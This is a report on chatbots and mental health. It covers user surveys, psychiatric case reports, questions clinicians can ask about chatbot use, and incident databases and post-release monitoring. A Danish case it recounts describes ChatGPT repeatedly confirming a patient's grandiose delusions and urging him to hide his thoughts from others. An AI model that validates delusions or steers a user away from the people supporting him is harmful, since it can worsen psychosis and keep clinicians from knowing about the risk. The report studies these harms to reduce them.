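Satisfaction may also depend on what other care people have. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes a survey in which about half of young users rated their AI support as neutral to negative. Those who used it in place of professional care were especially likely to do so. They may have been less satisfied because they were more unwell, or because a chatbot is a poor substitute for treatment.

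The public is more pessimistic about chatbots than users are. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) found that Americans were more likely to say chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than to say they help. The survey measured public opinion of chatbots, not their effects on users.

Whether the benefits outweigh the risks probably depends on the user. Someone with mild anxiety and no other support may well gain more than they risk, particularly if the chatbot encourages them to seek treatment. For someone with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, a chatbot that agrees with them can worsen their symptoms. Østergaard urges caution for this group, and the record studies, though limited, give good reason to follow that advice even when care is scarce.

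### Asking patients about chatbots

A clinician can learn about unstated risk and AI use outside treatment by asking the patient. The American Psychological Association's *Discussing AI use in therapy* offers guidance on how to raise the subject. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a British case report, suggests asking which chatbots a patient uses, how often, for what purpose, and how the use affects their work and relationships.

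A Danish case shows what such questions could uncover. A man in his twenties with no history of mental illness arrived at a psychiatric emergency department with grandiose delusions. He mentioned that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but staff did not ask him more about this. He kept messaging ChatGPT while in hospital, and its replies continued to confirm his beliefs. Its replies had also urged him to hide his thoughts from people who did not understand him.

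The patient's psychiatrist read his ChatGPT conversation only months after he had gone home. It showed how grandiose his beliefs had been and led to a final diagnosis of mania with psychotic symptoms. If staff had read it during his stay, they would at least have known that something outside the ward was supporting his delusions. The conversation cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the episode, because he was also under serious stress at the time.

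Asking patients whether they use a chatbot may not be enough. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, points out that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they tell it. Sophie Rottenberg, for example, could truthfully have said that she used ChatGPT for recipes and job applications without mentioning what else she told it. A therapist could also ask, "Is there anything you have told it that you haven't told me?"

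The evidence for asking patients about chatbot use consists mainly of case reports and expert advice. Nobody appears to have tested whether asking prevents harm. A trial could randomly assign clinics to ask every patient or continue as usual, then compare how many patients disclosed a risk their clinician had not known about. The question takes a minute and is unlikely to cause harm. Judd and colleagues cite research showing that asking about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts, and a question about chatbots is much less sensitive.

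The British case report also proposes a plan, agreed with the patient, to restrict chatbot use during acute psychosis. This has less evidence behind it and could do more harm, because a patient who talks to few people may lose a source of comfort. It makes most sense when the conversations clearly reinforce a delusion and someone else can offer company.

### Incident reports and monitoring after release

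Asking helps only people who see a clinician. Incident databases can include anyone, but most rely on news reports. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries about chatbots and self-harm in the OECD's monitor for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, from which software estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of the estimated harms came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of users with suicidal thoughts and one about harmful chatbot characters. Counting entries can therefore greatly understate the number of harms, but estimating that number from the entries can be mostly guesswork.

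Databases can also present a possible link as a cause. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) presents the Danish study as finding that chatbots can worsen delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. The researchers said they had not shown a causal link, so the entry is not evidence of confirmed injuries.

Mandatory reporting could produce better records, but existing laws were not written for this kind of harm. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the reporting rules in California and New York apply only to a few large developers and cover catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over AI. These rules would not normally cover the death of a single user. The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of serious incidents, but it does not require authorities to combine or publish the reports.

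Some harms are too private for incident reports to capture, so Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies. The present figures are uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues calculated a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, a 10% chance that harm per conversation had risen, and a 32% chance that the trend was too unclear to classify.

Monitoring after release has helped make aviation and medicines safer, but no comparable evidence exists for chatbots. The AI Act requires some providers to monitor their systems after release but does not specify how they should analyse the data. Monitoring also has to keep up with new models. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* notes that OpenAI had issued at least two new versions of ChatGPT since the researchers tested it. If a report does not record the version,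 readers cannot tell whether an update made things better or worse.

A company can see what its chatbot wrote but usually doesn't know what happened to the user afterwards, and a hospital that treats the user can't see the conversation. If patients agreed to share their chat logs, researchers could compare the conversations with the course of the illness. They could then check whether a delusion appeared before the chatbot first agreed with it, and whether there was a warning sign early enough for someone to act.
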